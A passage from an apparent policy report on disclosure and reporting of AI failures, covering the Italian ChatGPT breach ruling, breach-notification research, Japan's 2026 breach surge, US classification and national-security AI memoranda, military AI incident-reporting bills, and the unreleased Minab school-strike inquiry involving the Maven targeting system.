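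The court's reason concerned jurisdiction, not the leak itself. The authority in the EU country where a company has its main or only establishment takes the lead in cross-border cases. OpenAI formed its Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, four days after the leak, and the Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on February 15, 2024. By then the Garante had opened formal proceedings but not finished them.

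The Garante argued that it could still handle violations completed before that February, and that only continuing ones had to go to Ireland. Missing a 72-hour deadline in March 2023 would be a good example of a completed violation. But the Tribunale di Roma relied on a 2019 opinion in which the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities sit together, concluded that pending cases transfer when a company gains an EU establishment. The Garante pointed out that the opinion concerned "mainly" continuing violations. The judge replied that "mainly" doesn't mean "only", and that the test is whether the authority has already reached a final decision.

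The ruling makes sense because a company shouldn't face separate and perhaps contradictory decisions from every EU country. But it also means a company from outside the EU can fail to report, open an office in a member state, and move the unfinished case to that state's regulator. That regulator might be just as strict, but it would have to take over a case that another authority had spent years building.

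Nobody has established whether OpenAI broke the law by not notifying Italy. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the court "does not assess whether OpenAI failed to notify the Garante". Italian law allows this kind of judgment to be challenged only on points of law, in the Court of Cassation. The Garante has removed the decision from its website, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), although copies survive elsewhere.

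### Whether notification helps

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) provides the best-known estimate of the laws' benefits. Because states passed their laws in different years, the researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states that had just adopted a law and states that hadn't. Using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws cut identity theft from data breaches by about 6% on average.

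People who receive a breach notice can cancel a card or freeze their credit before a thief uses the data. A company that expects to have to write to all its customers after a breach also has a stronger reason to protect their data.

The estimate is fairly fragile. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. Victims often don't know how a thief got their details, and publicity about breaches may lead more of them to complain, which would hide some of the benefit. A notice helps most when the recipient can do something about the leak, such as replacing a credit card. It helps less when the leak is a conversation with a chatbot about an illness, because the recipient can't make that information private again.

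Compulsory notification may also lead a company to write less down. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, insurers, technical investigators and others who handle breaches. Lawsuits often follow a notice, so companies tend to call a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires the investigators. Communications made for legal advice can be privileged, so the other side can't demand them in court.

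Lawyers have good reason to doubt that courts will uphold the privilege. After a breach in 2019, the bank Capital One hired the security firm Mandiant through its lawyers, but in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without a lawsuit.

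The lesson for other companies was to share less. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that lawyers often tell investigators to leave out recommendations, limit who may read the report, or write no report at all. The company's own security staff may then never get a full account of what went wrong, and insurers, who could compare hundreds of breaches, get even less. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a duty to disclose discourages a firm from looking for problems. Here the company does investigate, but its lawyers keep the explanation from the people who could use it.

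Privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts, so a regulator can still ask which server the intruder entered and when. It may also let some investigators speak more bluntly, because they know that an opponent won't read their words in court. The interviews show that the practice exists and why, but not in what share of breaches it suppresses useful information. Before 2003, outsiders often didn't even learn that a breach had happened, so a short, cautious notice is an improvement, even one written entirely by a lawyer.

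The fear also comes more from lawsuits than from notification itself. CIRCIA's ban on using reports in court is meant to separate the two, but it protects only the report to CISA, not everything the investigators find. Losing written findings could be especially serious for AI failures, because investigators may need logs, prompts and repeated tests to explain why an assistant disclosed a file, whereas a stolen password can be explained in a sentence.

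### Japan's surge in October 2026

In Japan, a company must report a leak that probably resulted from wrongdoing, however few people it affects, so no harm test applies in a hacking case. The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, expects a preliminary report within three to five days of discovery.

In October 2026 the commission published preliminary figures on unauthorised access for the first time, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The monthly counts come from the commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, a one-page summary of recent trends.

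| Month in 2026 | Reports | Over 1 million people affected | Number affected unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 6 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 0 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 5 | 57 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 22 | 197 |

Reports rose from about 10 a day in September to 52 a day in the first half of October. The total since April, 2,094, was already well above the previous fiscal year's 1,256. A yearly report would not have shown this until 2027, too late to warn anyone. The government had called its ministries together by October 8 and warned businesses the next day.

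Part of the increase may come from the commission counting the same event more than once, since a company and the contractor that lost its data may both report it. On November 13 an attack on KARTE, a service businesses use to send information to customers, led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each of them filed a report, that one attack would produce more reports of unauthorised access than the commission counted from April 1 to October 16. Publicity may also have led companies to check their systems and find older intrusions.

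Double reporting and publicity probably don't explain the whole increase. Breaches affecting more than a million people rose from 5 in September to 22 in half of October, and few companies would overlook a breach of that size for long. The commission's figures exclude government bodies, and also finance, telecommunications and other sectors that report through their own ministries.

The figures don't show how the attackers got in. The commission's table has columns for the number of people affected but none for the cause or whether AI was involved. *Double Trouble* describes many of the attacks as "powered by AI tools" in its introduction but later says only that AI is thought to have helped.

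Better evidence for AI's role comes from Japan's National Cybersecurity Office, which judged on October 26 that attackers were very likely using AI to examine their targets and break in, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). The office described attackers who searched public websites exhaustively for a way in, then fairly quickly found the database and took personal information. This pattern fits AI agents well, though skilled criminals using ordinary scanning software can work in much the same way.

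Even if AI was behind most of the attacks, few of them would count as AI failures, because a criminal's tool that breaks into a shop's database has done what its user wanted. A researcher looking for failures needs to separate those attacks from leaks in which the victim's own AI system gave the data away, but breach counts include both. More detailed forms don't necessarily solve this. On CISA's new form, as Mascellino describes it, companies report whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider threat. A company whose AI assistant had emailed a customer list to the wrong person would find it hard to choose among those categories.

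### Breach records and the five tests

The table compares the main breach records with OpenAI's own account of the ChatGPT leak.

| Record | Fixed trigger | Event-level record | AI identified | Cause described | Exposure known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's published notices | Yes, but the company judges whether anyone took data | Yes, above 500 residents | Rarely | Usually vague | No |
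| GDPR reports to authorities | Partly, since the company judges the risk | Not routinely published | Not required | To the authority | No |
| US health breach list | Yes, with a presumption of breach | Yes, from 500 people | No | Broad category | No |
| SEC filings | Partly, since the company judges materiality | Yes | Rarely | Briefly | No |
| Japan's monthly counts | Yes, for suspected wrongdoing | No | No | No | No |
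| OpenAI's account | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Breach laws have a better trigger for disclosure than city records do, and several of them produce a public entry for each event. They are weakest on exposure, because most of these records give the number of people affected, which measures the size of a leak rather than how much people used the system.

OpenAI's account is the most informative record in the table, and no breach law specified what it had to contain. OpenAI named the faulty library, explained the sequence of events and gave the share of active subscribers whose payment details might have been exposed. But users had already seen strangers' chat titles, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the leak secret. Its disclosure in March 2023 is therefore weak evidence of what it, or any other developer, would do about a leak that only its own engineers had noticed.

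## Secrecy rules for classified AI systems

A person who tells the public about a failure in a classified AI system may be committing a crime, whereas a company may be breaking the law if it hides a reportable data breach. The secrecy depends on an official's judgement that releasing the facts could damage national security, and a presidential order limits the grounds for classifying them.

### Who may classify a failure

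Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009, allows the president, the vice president, agency heads and the officials they authorise to make the initial decision to classify information. The US military has hundreds of officials with this authority, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026).

Under the order, an official may classify information only if it belongs to the government or is under its control, and falls into one of eight categories. The official must also conclude that its unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to describe the damage. The level depends on the expected damage: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official must not classify the information if there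 is significant doubt about the need to do so.

One category of classifiable information covers military plans, weapons and operations, and another covers the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems related to national security. Almost any failure of a military AI system reveals a vulnerability, so these categories exclude very few failures. The requirement to describe the damage that disclosure would cause is a stricter limit on classification.

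Most people who mark a document as secret don't decide for themselves what should be secret. They copy the marking from an earlier document or follow a classification guide, which lists the secret facts about a programme. If the guide lists a targeting system's error rate, an engineer who measures a bad one has to mark it secret. The decision that keeps a failure secret may therefore have been made years earlier, by an official who was trying to protect the system's strengths.

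The order forbids officials to classify information to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to prevent embarrassment. This ban depends on the official's purpose, which an outsider can rarely prove. An official may be embarrassed by a report and also sincerely believe that releasing it would help an enemy. US courts have accepted that the government can classify information about illegal conduct if its release would harm national security.

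A person who leaks secrets can go to prison, while an official who wrongly classifies something faces at most an administrative penalty, such as a reprimand or dismissal. In 2011 J. William Leonard asked the office that oversees classification, which he had once directed, to punish officials for classifying a National Security Agency document that he thought contained no secrets. The office rejected his complaint the following year. People with authorised access can challenge a classification internally, and the order protects them from retaliation. Outsiders can ask an agency to review a document for release, but they have to know enough to describe it.

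A doubtful claim of secrecy can last for decades, as one did after a 1948 aircraft accident. A B-29 bomber carrying secret equipment crashed near Waycross, Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, it contained little about the secret equipment and a good deal about neglected work to prevent engine fires. A federal appeals court declined to reopen the case in 2005, partly because details of how the bomber worked could have seemed sensitive at the time. The Air Force had relied on the state secrets privilege, which applies in lawsuits, rather than on a classification order, but people seeking classified records face much the same difficulty.

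According to Lawrence, the Pentagon acknowledged in an August 2026 notice that outdated tools were causing high error rates and frequent over-classification. That October, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial, within six months, of an Air Force system that uses AI to help with classification. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's authoritative reference for all original classification decisions. The department might then release more information, but if the system wrongly marked documents as secret, few people outside the department could detect that AI failure.

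### What an outsider can request

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records. Its first exemption covers records that an executive order allows the government to keep secret and that are "in fact properly classified". Congress added the quoted words in 1974 so that judges could check whether a record was properly classified, if necessary by reading it in private. In practice, judges give substantial weight to an agency's account of the harm disclosure would cause, because they have no independent way of knowing how an enemy could use the information.

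An agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the secret parts. It may refuse to confirm or deny that the record exists if the answer would itself reveal a secret. Under the executive order, a senior official can classify a document after someone has requested it, so a reporter's request about a military AI failure could lead an official to classify the documents about it.

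It is also hard to know what to ask for. Most federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI, but the inventories leave out AI in national security systems, and military AI has no equivalent of San José's public register. US law defines national security systems as government information systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons or other work critical to such missions, as well as systems that handle classified information. Payroll and similar routine systems don't count. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, so it can cover a system whose failures involve nothing secret.

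### Who can learn of it in secret

Inspectors general can read classified records and audit secret programmes, and they often publish unclassified versions of their findings. The defense secretary can stop an audit that involves sensitive operations or intelligence, but the department's inspector general must then tell Congress. President Donald Trump dismissed that inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025, which may make their successors more cautious. Military investigators can establish facts that the public doesn't see, as in the inquiry into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

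The National Security Act requires intelligence agencies to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about any significant intelligence failure. Few other reporting triggers in national security law mention failure, but the agency judges what is significant. The duty doesn't cover a weapon that hits the wrong target because of a software fault. For failures like that, the Armed Services Committees depend largely on briefings and on the conditions they write into the annual defence bill. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, so the committees have some reason to want written reporting duties. Members who learn of a failure in a classified briefing can press for a fix or cut the programme's funding, but they generally can't tell voters why.

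To see classified information, a contractor's staff need both a security clearance and a reason to know that particular information. An engineer who fixes a model for the Army may never hear that the Navy's version has the same fault. A developer whose model runs on a classified network might not see the questions users ask or the answers they get. The developer could then know much less about the model's failures in military use than about the failures its ordinary customers encounter.

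### The 2024 framework

In October 2024 President Joe Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25. The White House's accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) barred agencies from some uses of AI in national security systems and set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses, those in which an AI output is a principal basis for a decision that could create serious risks to safety, rights or national security. Autonomous weapons remained under a separate Defense Department directive.

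An agency that classed AI software as high-impact had to document possible failure modes before using it, test it in realistic conditions and monitor it afterwards. It also had to send the president's national security adviser an annual inventory of its high-impact uses, with the risks of each and how the agency was managing them. The inventory was not for publication, and it didn't have to list individual errors. For example, if software searching drone footage for missile launchers labeled a bus as one and an analyst noticed in time, the agency could leave the error out.

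The framework was clearer about misuse than about malfunction. It required agencies to have a process for reporting and investigating "incidents of AI misuse". An analyst who got a wrong answer while using the drone software as instructed had not misused it. The framework also included the task "Document AI misuse, AI incidents, and lessons learned", which would have covered the bus incident. But this was on a list of tasks that agencies "should" consider giving to their oversight officials, so an agency could apparently leave it out.

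Each year, an agency's privacy and civil liberties officer or a similar official had to report on AI oversight, in unclassified form as far as practicable, and the agency had to publish as much of the report as secrecy law allowed. The defense secretary and the director of national intelligence also had to publish the number of waivers that let AI systems skip one or more safeguards, and how many were still active. These figures would not have shown what went wrong after a waiver was granted.

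The framework also directed agencies to update their whistleblower procedures so that anyone using AI for military or intelligence work could report to an oversight official any harm to safety, privacy or civil liberties. For a failure like the mislabelled bus, the analyst's willingness to speak up would probably have mattered more than any of the formal reports.

### What replaced it

Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its "associated guidance" on June 5, 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the memorandum outdated and said it "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". EPIC, a US privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum promises to respect constitutional rights but gives agencies little guidance on how to do so.

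The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), leaves the details of reporting to a later policy. It gave the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for these systems, and the White House budget office 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to issue a policy on governing AI in them, "including implementation and reporting requirements". A classified annex was due by the same date. It is unclear whether the government issued either document on time. The memorandum doesn't require the government to publish the policy, so any rules on reporting AI failures could be kept from the public.

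The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing and recovering from degraded performance or data loss, including technical malfunctions and attacks. The term appears nowhere else in the text, so the definition doesn't require any agency to carry out AI incident response. The drafters may have cut a passage that used the term, or meant it for the annex or the later policy. If the policy adopts the definition, it could leave out many failures that don't involve a decline in performance, such as those of software that has always confused buses with missile launchers.

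NSPM-11 requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head who grants an exception must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum sets no such deadline for reporting an AI failure, however serious.

One provision could reveal some failures to the government by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". A developer that wants to retrain the drone software would have to tell the government, and presumably explain why the change was needed. Like the duty on device manufacturers to report corrections, this requirement applies only if the developer changes something.

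A week later, Trump signed a memorandum on the cybersecurity of the same systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) is much more specific about incidents. It gave the director of the National Security Agency 60 days to recommend reporting standards, including thresholds for compulsory reports, and gave the committee another 60 days to adopt them. Agencies must then report incidents that meet the thresholds to senior government officials. They must also keep a yearly inventory of their national security systems. An AI agent copying secret files to the wrong network might well count as a cybersecurity incident, but the mislabelled bus probably would not.

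### Two proposals in Congress

Section 1501 of the May 2026 draft of H.R. 8800, the House's annual defence bill, would create a Defense Department programme to collect and analyse reports of AI incidents (Wiley, a law firm, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, 2026). S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on June 2, would instead put a reporting duty in the contracts of companies that supply the most capable models.

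| | H.R. 8800, May draft | S. 4656 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Troops, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors, though it is unclear who must | Companies that supply "frontier" models, as designated by the defense secretary |
| What they report | Actual or foreseeable unintended harm, operation outside approved guardrails, materially worse performance, and vulnerabilities | Theft, tampering, serious vulnerabilities, and worrying model behaviour not disclosed before |
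| Deadline | Apparently left to the department | 72 hours for theft or tampering, 7 days for vulnerabilities and behaviour |
| Who receives the report | The official in charge of the programme | Defense Department offices, the National Security Agency's AI security centre and Cyber Command |
| Notice to Congress | None described by Wiley | Armed Services Committees, within 7 days |

The House programme would cover the mislabelled bus, because acting on the label could foreseeably have caused unintended harm. It would also let the analyst make a protected report. Contractors would have limited protection, however. A company that reports in good faith would not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone", but the department could still act on anything it discovers while following up. Wiley expects some contractors may hesitate to show the government unfinished models.

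S. 4656 applies less clearly to the bus case. Its clause on worrying behaviour covers significant risks to national security or to the department's operations, personnel and systems, but doesn't mention risks to foreign civilians. The clause also covers only behaviour that the supplier hasn't already disclosed, so a supplier that listed "may confuse large vehicles" among its product's limitations might have nothing to report. The supplier may also never learn of the error, though the bill separately requires notice to Congress of covered incidents that the department discovers itself.

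The Senate bill has stronger rules on when reports are due and who must be told. If a company found that someone had stolen its model, the committees should know within about ten days. Another section would require the department to keep logs adequate for investigations before it deployed high-consequence AI, including software that recommends targets. Investigators could use those logs to establish the cause of a failure months later. Through a drafting error, the bill's deadline for telling Congress refers to reports under subsection (b), which covers guidance, instead of subsection (c), which covers the reports.

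Neither proposal would send reports to the public, and neither appears to have become law by early December 2026. MeriTalk reports that the House passed its defence bill, including the AI incident programme, by 219 votes to 206 on July 22. Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version on July 14, partly over military action involving Iran. POGO, a government watchdog, later described the defence bill as "almost done", but Congress was still considering additions to it on December 3. S. 4656 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee in June and seems to have gone no further.

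### Which facts an enemy could use

The best argument for secrecy is that an enemy can exploit a disclosed AI failure. If the military reveals that its software misses launchers under a certain kind of netting, the enemy will use that netting. Disclosing false alarms can help the enemy just as much. If it knows which shapes the software mistakes for launchers, it can build cheap decoys to draw fire away from the real ones.

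Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in Lawrence's article that an adversary can work out sensitive information by combining separate declassified pieces. If the military published monthly error counts for each region, an enemy that changed its camouflage in March could check the April count to see whether the change had worked. Without those counts, it could find out only by risking its equipment.

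These arguments apply to some facts much more than others, and the US government has sometimes published a great deal about a military software failure. In February 1991 a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. A year later the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published the cause in *Patriot Missile Defense*. The system counted time in tenths of a second, but its computer stored that fraction slightly inaccurately, losing about 0.000000095 seconds per count. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts:

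3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

That was enough to shift the radar's search area for the incoming missile by 687 metres. The Army had already learned of the problem from Israel and written a correction, which reached Dhahran the day after the attack. It had also warned Patriot users that "very long" running times could cause trouble, but hadn't said how long was too long. A more exact warning might have saved lives, and the Army could have given it to the crews without making it public.

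The comparison with AI is imperfect. Correcting the clock removed the Patriot's fault, so an enemy gained little from reading about it. Retraining an image-recognition model may only make an error less frequent, and other models trained on similar data may share it. The exact conditions that cause an AI to fail can therefore stay sensitive long after the developer issues a new version.

Military aviation offers a better model for routine reporting. The US Air Force publishes rates of serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours for many of its aircraft, so readers can compare accidents with the amount of flying. After a serious crash, it usually runs two investigations. One is confidential, so that crews speak freely, and the other normally leads to a public report. A crash is hard to hide, whereas only one analyst may know about a wrong label on a screen. But the Air Force can publish accident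 rates for combat aircraft without revealing their vulnerabilities in combat.

Here is a rough division of the facts about an AI failure, based on the five tests of usable failure data.

| Fact | What an enemy could learn | When release seems reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| The rule for what counts as a failure | Almost nothing | Immediately |
| That a failure happened, and whether it hurt anyone | Perhaps where the military was using AI | After the operation |
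| The type of AI | A general capability, often already public | With the event, unless the system's existence is secret |
| A broad cause, such as old data or a misread output | Little | Once investigators have established it |
| The exact conditions that caused the error | How to hide or build decoys | After tests confirm a fix, or not at all |
| How much the military used the system | How heavily it relies on AI | Yearly, in wide ranges |

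In the bus case, the military could disclose that image-recognition software had mistaken a civilian vehicle for a weapon, that an analyst had caught the error, and that the training data had contained too few civilian vehicles, while withholding the camera angle, the location and the software version. This would be enough to warn other agencies buying similar software and to show researchers that a human check had worked.

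The classification order already requires officials to mark which portions of a document are secret, so investigators could put the releasable facts in a separate opening paragraph. That paragraph would be easier to obtain through a records request.

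## The Minab school strike and the unreleased inquiry

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting platform. The US military opened an inquiry into the school strike but had not published its findings nine months later.

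*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor put the death toll at 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, and that a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Earlier figures were higher. In March the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, cited a reported 168 (OHCHR, 2026), and Iranian officials were still giving a figure above 175 in July. The prosecutor's and the mission's counts are probably more reliable because they include breakdowns.

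The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was inside the base's perimeter until a dividing wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

### The first official statements

Reuters reported on March 5 that an initial military inquiry had found that US forces were probably responsible. Three days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told *60 Minutes* that "we're still investigating". His office referred questions about AI to Central Command, which directs US operations in the region. Central Command declined to comment, citing the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

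The military had begun a formal investigation by March 11, according to an unnamed official cited in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026). The next day, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target (Air Force Times).

Officials were much more forthcoming about AI when it reflected well on them. That same month Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, praised AI tools that let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government went further in June, when it defended a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's AI business in a lawsuit by saying that the military had used Musk's Grok model for strikes on Iran. Officials were therefore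 open about the military's general use of AI but would not discuss its use in one failed strike.

On May 19 Cooper told a House committee that the attack on the school "correlated" with a US strike. He said the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. President Donald Trump said in June that "mistakes are made", but on June 24 he said, "I don't think it was us."

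### An inquiry that stayed inside the Pentagon

A general from outside Central Command, whom the Pentagon has not named, led the investigation. Lawmakers say he submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to the Egypt Independent. A US official told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the delay was due to further investigation of failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That could well be true, but the military could still have published a short interim account.

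The findings didn't reach many people inside the military either. Analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, normally review all the available intelligence after a notable strike to work out what happened. By early July nobody had ordered that review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which summarises CNN's reporting. Sources said Central Command had also "locked down" the investigators' interviews, so only a few officers could read them, although commanders still launching strikes could have used the information.

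One official told CNN that the independent investigation replaced the missing review and that the two could not run at the same time. Another source said that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when an agency assessment contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. If the second explanation is right, the military avoided an unwelcome finding by not conducting the review, much as a firm in Polinsky and Shavell's model may choose not to test its product.

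A Pentagon centre for preventing civilian harm might have investigated too. It had shrunk from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and officials told The Intercept (2026) that the remaining staff could not look into major incidents such as Minab.

Twenty-five Democratic senators sent the Pentagon a letter on July 13, 2026, asking for the complete investigation, an unclassified version for publication, a plan to prevent a recurrence, and a briefing. They gave the Pentagon a week to respond (U.S. Senate, 2026). A Pentagon official said the investigation was "ongoing" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A letter from senators, unlike a subpoena, doesn't oblige anyone to answer. Tim Kaine, one of the signatories, followed up on July 24 with more practical questions, including who still had to approve the report and by what criteria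 (Kaine, 2026).

The UN mission published its own conclusions on September 17, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission found that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective. It also rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had hit the school by accident (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, so they had to work without the US military's records.

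In mid-October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the Pentagon's report until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest. The report had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's article. On November 26 O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings, and there is no sign that it had done so by early December.

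The ban on using classification to hide embarrassing facts does little here, because the Pentagon can withhold even the unclassified parts of the inquiry as long as it calls the inquiry "ongoing". No official has to argue that releasing those parts would damage national security.

### What unnamed officials said about Maven

The Maven Smart System combines military data from many sources, including software that recognises objects in images. Palantir, a US data company, is its main software integrator, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Staff can use it to plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days.

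No US official has publicly explained how the school became a target. Unnamed officials have given journalists three partial explanations, some better supported than others.

The best-supported explanation is outdated intelligence. According to press reports, an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a tool that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Others reviewed the site several times afterwards without correcting the database. The senators repeat this account with the caveat "if accurate". Satellite images and the school's website confirm that information about the school was available, but they can't show what any analyst wrote.

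CNN's sources said that the targeting system carried warnings about the age of the intelligence and that commanders disregarded them for "expediency".

Over-reliance on AI is the most disputed explanation. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited similar sources. By September, press accounts of the unpublished review listed reliance on Maven among the causes. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstates this, since the Pentagon has published no such conclusion. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site and that some Central Command staff trusted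 its recommendations too much.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. If the database listed the school as a military site, Maven could have recommended it as a target while working as designed. The recommendation would still have been wrong, so this would be an AI failure in the broad sense, even though a person had left the record uncorrected. Retraining a model wouldn't fix the problem, but linking the analysts' notes to the targeting database might, as might requiring someone to check old entries before a strike. The sources also have their own interests, since blaming people protects an expensive programme, while those who approved the target benefit if the software is blamed.

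The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), a machine-written entry dated March 13 in its public incident monitor, states as fact that Maven's recommendations contributed to the attack. A researcher who counted this entry as a confirmed AI failure would be relying on a press article published before the investigators had finished their work.

### What the developers can know

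Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The statement leaves open what counts as a fault. A program that passes on a false record unchanged has not malfunctioned, but its designers can still make the record's age easy or hard to notice.

Maven reportedly also ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). Press reports disagree about Claude's wider role. The New York Times wrote that Claude didn't directly create targets but helped to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder wrote that it suggested roughly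 1,000 targets on the first day, while heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that it apparently had no decisive part in choosing them.

Amodei's answer is convenient for Anthropic, but it may also be the only one he could give. If Claude summarised the site's file and left out a warning, Anthropic would need the military's classified records to find the error. Without them, it could unknowingly sell a model with the same weakness to other customers. A medical device manufacturer has the right to hear from a hospital about a death involving its device, but nothing public suggests that Anthropic has a similar right here.

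The military may not have complete records either. In early 2024 a senior US official boasted that AI had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq, but Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.

### The missing data

Researchers cannot judge whether Maven failed at Minab, or how likely it is to fail again, without at least four things that the Pentagon has not released.

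| Missing information | Question it would help to answer | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Maven's output for the school | Did the system propose the site, or only display a target that people had already chosen? | Unnamed officials say it recommended the site |
| Its confidence, and any warning it displayed | Did staff dismiss a doubt, or never see one? | Unnamed officials mention warnings about old intelligence |
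| The time people spent checking | Was human approval a real check? | The overall pace of strikes |
| How often such errors occur | Was Minab a rare accident? | Total targets struck, but no count of errors |

The pace of the strikes is a poor measure of how long staff spent checking each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many people worked in parallel and planners had prepared target lists in advance, so staff could have spent hours on the school's file in January or a few seconds on it in February.

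The error rate is just as uncertain. O'Connor puts the number of targets struck in the first month at 13,000. If one in a thousand had a record as outdated as the school's, there would have been 13 such mistakes, and most would have attracted far less attention than the school strike. Someone would have to examine a sample of ordinary strikes to find them. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides.

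Military officials have not always regarded error rates as too sensitive to share. In 2024 an Army officer told Bloomberg that human analysts correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, falling to less than 30% in snow. Those figures would not settle the Minab case, because recognising a tank in a picture is a different task from knowing what a building is used for.

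### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on March 23, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing its pilot. The Patriot followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, so it wasn't AI in the current sense, but its crews faced the same problem of when to trust a computer's output.

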